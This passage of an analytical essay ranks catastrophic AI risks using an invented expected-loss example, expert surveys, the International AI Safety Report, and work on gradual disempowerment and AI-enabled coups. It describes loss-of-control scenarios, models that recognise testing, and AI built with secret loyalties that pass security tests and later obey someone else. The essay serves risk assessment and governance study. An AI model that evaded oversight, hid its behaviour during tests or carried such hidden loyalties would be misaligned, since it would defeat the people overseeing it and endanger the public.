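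An annual probability floor of 0.5% removes loss of control from consideration, but this result depends on the unit of time. An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to about 1% over ten years, so a regulator who applied the same floor to each decade would keep loss of control in the ranking.

Option value has no row in the table because it ranks decisions, and most of the table describes events. The exception is the release of the weights, which a developer chooses and can't undo. If the developer hosts the model instead, the chance of misuse is the same, and withdrawing the model after a year would end the misuse, then the expected loss falls from 145 to 16. Hosting is therefore better unless publication brings extra benefits worth more than 129. The first-year score is 16 for both hosting and publishing, so it doesn't reflect this advantage.

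### How experts rank AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides real rankings to compare with these. Its 272 experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, seeing one another's anonymous answers and revising their own. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among the study's five levels of severity. These five risks had the highest average severity out of 24:

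| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same, with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and self-copying, whether or not a person misuses them. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

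The average severities are almost identical and the uncertainty ranges for catastrophe overlap, so the exact order means little, but it does change with the measure used. Competitive dynamics ties for first on average severity but ranks fourth on the chance of catastrophe, which falls below 10% once governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. With the same precautions, the chance stays above 10% for environmental harm and inequality, although neither is in the top five by severity.

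Some of the rules can't rank the experts' risks. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with safeguards. A probability floor of 0.5% would therefore keep all of them, and a cap at a level that other industries tolerate would reject all of them. A lexical rule would need the chance of an unrecoverable outcome, which the experts did not estimate.

The top severity level, "catastrophic", is too broad to stand in for irreversible harm. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would reach its $100 billion threshold by losing a year's work, even if society was flourishing. The study's severity scale mentions reversibility only for environmental damage, where it classes the extinction of a species as "severe", one level below the top. For democracy, it classes an authoritarian takeover as "severe" and authoritarian "lock-in"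 as "catastrophic", which is close to a distinction based on duration. The study concedes that lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths, rather than to the one million deaths at the same level.

Probabilities are much lower when catastrophe is defined by a higher death toll. The study cites forecasting tournaments that gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 when catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. But different people made those forecasts, and according to the study, domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do, so the threshold explains only part of the gap.

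The experts also each picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (chosen by 26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). This ranking differed in places from the ranking by severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. The study suggests that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or may care about something the severity scale leaves out. Permanence could be part of the explanation, since one expert chose overreliance after looking for risks that were "potentially irreversible once they manifest", and left out privacy breaches as easier to mitigate.

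Comments from individual experts give a rough idea of how they see recovery. One compared AI-enabled cyberattacks to earthquakes, which people can't prevent but can recover from if they prepare. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and find the change "near impossible to reverse". A third expected power centralisation to be hard to reverse by technical means because the companies that build AI also capture its benefits. These comments fit the short duration given to the cyberattack in the invented example, but they are opinions, not estimates of recovery time.

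MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* displays the study's results as a grid of severity against likelihood. It shows how the experts spread their probability across all five severity levels, which keeps some of the information that an ordinary matrix loses by putting each risk in one cell. It doesn't include recovery times, because the experts weren't asked for them.

Which risk to work on first also depends on how easy each one is to reduce, which the experts did not judge, so priorities can differ from the ranking by severity. In the invented example at 2%, a safeguard that halved the chance of losing control would prevent 25 units of expected harm. A safeguard that cut misuse of released weights by a tenth would prevent 14.5, even though misuse is the larger risk.

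### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

That "or" covers very different harms. If people in the invented example regained control after ten years of great effort, the expected loss at 2% would fall from 50 to 9, and loss of control would drop from third place to last. A developer who reports a risk of losing control therefore needs to say how much of that risk is the risk of never regaining control.

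Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think human extinction is a plausible result. Bengio and colleagues do not settle on a probability. They name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The first two are getting harder to measure because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Developers have more control over the third because they can decide what a model may access and do without approval.

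Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause loss of control. It also found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so low probability estimates from that period need regular revision.

On the other risks in the invented example, the report gives more evidence about likelihood than about recovery:

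- **Cyberattacks.** Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it is uncertain.
- **Biological weapons.** Several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. It is unclear how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold attackers back.
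- **Manipulation.** AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but its use for manipulation outside the laboratory was not yet widespread.
- **Released weights.** Nobody can recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and the developer can't monitor what people do with them.

Only the last of these has much information about duration, and it concerns the release more than the harm. The invented example's figure of 30 years for manipulation is a guess that no study in the report could confirm or refute.

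Bengio and colleagues separate active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI for decisions and important social functions. Their evidence on dependence comes mostly from studies of individuals. In one study, after three months of working with AI, clinicians were about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. Such a loss may be temporary, and there are few long-term studies to show whether skills return. They call it "highly speculative" that many small losses could add up to a society-wide one.

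### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system planning a takeover and without any sudden jump in AI ability.

They first argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But these systems also need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to employ people and make things that people want. Governments likewise depend on taxes from citizens' work. If AI replaces most human labour, a state funded by taxes from AI companies has much less reason to listen to its citizens.

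Competition would drive the change. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose ground to one that didn't, and young people would have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI was about to match. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics too.

Kulveit and colleagues argue for permanence by comparing a society run by AI with past tyrannies. Even the worst regimes relied on human workers and officials, so people had some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A society run by AI would not depend on people in this way. This is a good reason to think recovery would be harder than in the past, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, since people might still control some of the AI systems or keep legal rights over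 them.

They call the risk "substantial" but give no numerical probability when making their case. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such accounts, including theirs, and observes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

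Gradual disempowerment is hard to place in a risk matrix. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as many smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. An assessor would find nothing severe when rating each disruption separately, but rating only the critical event would leave out the earlier damage that made it catastrophic.

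A gradual loss of human control also scores low under any rule that counts only early harm. In Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, the economy grows quickly and people may live as well as they do now, but they lose the ability to direct the economy. Suppose society has a 0.1% chance this year of starting on an irreversible path that does no measurable harm for 20 years and then 1,000 units of harm every year after that. The first-year and five-year scores are both zero. The full-duration score, at a 2% discount rate, is about 34, more than three times the cyberattack's.

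### AI-enabled seizures of power

People could also quickly lose control of their government to other people. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), AI more broadly capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Forethought's shorter summary, *AI-enabled coups*, identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely to try.

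Forethought identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass security tests but later obey someone else. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. Replacing them with AI would make a coup more likely to succeed. It would also make the new regime harder to remove, because the regime would no longer need the officers and civil servants who might later have turned against it. An assessor who estimated the chance of a coup and the chance of recovery separately would therefore underestimate the risk of a lasting coup. Nagaraj and Lee found a similar underestimate for attacks on financial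 AI agents.

The severity of a power seizure and the time needed to recover from it also depend partly on its scale and on how widely powerful AI is available. If one country falls to a coup, its neighbours may shelter opponents, impose sanctions or outlast the regime. Those outside pressures may fail if the group controls AI systems far stronger than anyone else's. Keeping model weights secret can help prevent misuse, but it can also concentrate power. Instead of developers publishing the weights, a government could give courts, legislators and rival agencies supervised access to the same systems.

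### Risks that the frameworks leave out

The companies' main thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and, in Anthropic's case, misaligned AI. They omit or cover only lightly several of the risks with the strongest arguments that the harm would be permanent.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit a threshold based on one model's abilities, because it results from many companies' models replacing people over many years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that much of the work of managing it would happen after models are released, through policies on how society adopts AI and how people meet their economic needs. A company can reasonably leave some of this work out of its framework, but then nobody will do it unless governments do. California's law would not help, because it covers single incidents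 that cause deaths or property damage, and gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of influence.

Seizures of power fall outside the thresholds for a different reason. If a company's leaders made a model loyal to themselves, it would be doing what they intended, so Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI would not cover it. Company leaders also make the final decisions under these frameworks, which is weak protection against a danger that Forethought associates partly with them. Outside audits of training data and of access to the most powerful internal models would address this danger more directly than another capability test.

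Coverage of mass manipulation is uneven. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework, while the EU Code requires companies to assess manipulation. The companies' frameworks best cover cyberattacks and pandemics, the two risks with the shortest durations in the invented example. This might reflect how easy the risks are to test for as much as any judgement about their importance.

### Which results survive different inputs

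Some results from the invented example are fairly robust. Counting the whole duration ranks released weights above the pandemic at any discount rate below about 37%, and above manipulation at every rate. Hosting also keeps its advantage over publishing as long as the misuse would otherwise last for years and withdrawal would end it. Loss of control stays at the bottom of the matrix too, but this is a defect of the method, since no increase in its harm would raise its score above 4.

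The matrix ranking is less stable in other cases. If every harm were four times as large, the order of expected losses would stay the same. In the matrix, however, released weights would rank first with 9, manipulation's score would double to 8 and tie with the pandemic's, and the cyberattack's score would stay at 6.

Changing how long one risk lasts can also change the ranking by expected loss. If people misused the released weights for five years instead of ten, the score for released weights at 2% would fall to 76, below the score for manipulation.

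Loss of control changes rank the most. Its rank by expected loss depends on the discount rate and its annual probability. It ranks above the cyberattack if the discount rate is below about 10.5%, above the pandemic if the rate is below 2.0%, above manipulation if it is below 1.0%, and above the released weights if it is below 0.65%. At a 2% discount rate, loss of control ranks last if its annual probability is below 0.02% and first if its probability is above 0.29%.

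Experts disagree by more than that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about 0.04% a year. If the two risks were equally likely, loss of control would score 20 and rank fourth. With a 25% chance this century, it would score about 190 and rank first. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), roughly 40% of the AI researchers in an earlier survey saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The paper's own survey found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Better knowledge might narrow the disagreement, but probably not enough to settle a ranking this sensitive to the estimated probability.

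Permanence matters more when the discount rate is lower. If people regained control after 100 years rather than never, the expected loss would fall only from 50 to 43 at a 2% rate. At 0.5% it would fall from 200 to 79, and loss of control would drop from first place to third. An assessor who gives the distant future nearly full weight therefore needs good evidence that a loss would be permanent, while one who uses 2% mainly needs to know that it would last for generations.

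Dropping the assumption that the risks are separate changes the ranking most. Suppose 1% of mass manipulation campaigns left citizens permanently unable to govern themselves, a loss of 1,000 units a year. At a 2% discount rate, the expected loss from manipulation would rise from 90 to about 189, above that from released weights. Manipulation would also move to first place under the lexical rule, because its 0.2% annual chance of permanent loss would be twice that of loss of control. A typical campaign would still score 4 on the matrix, because that score is based on first-year harm.
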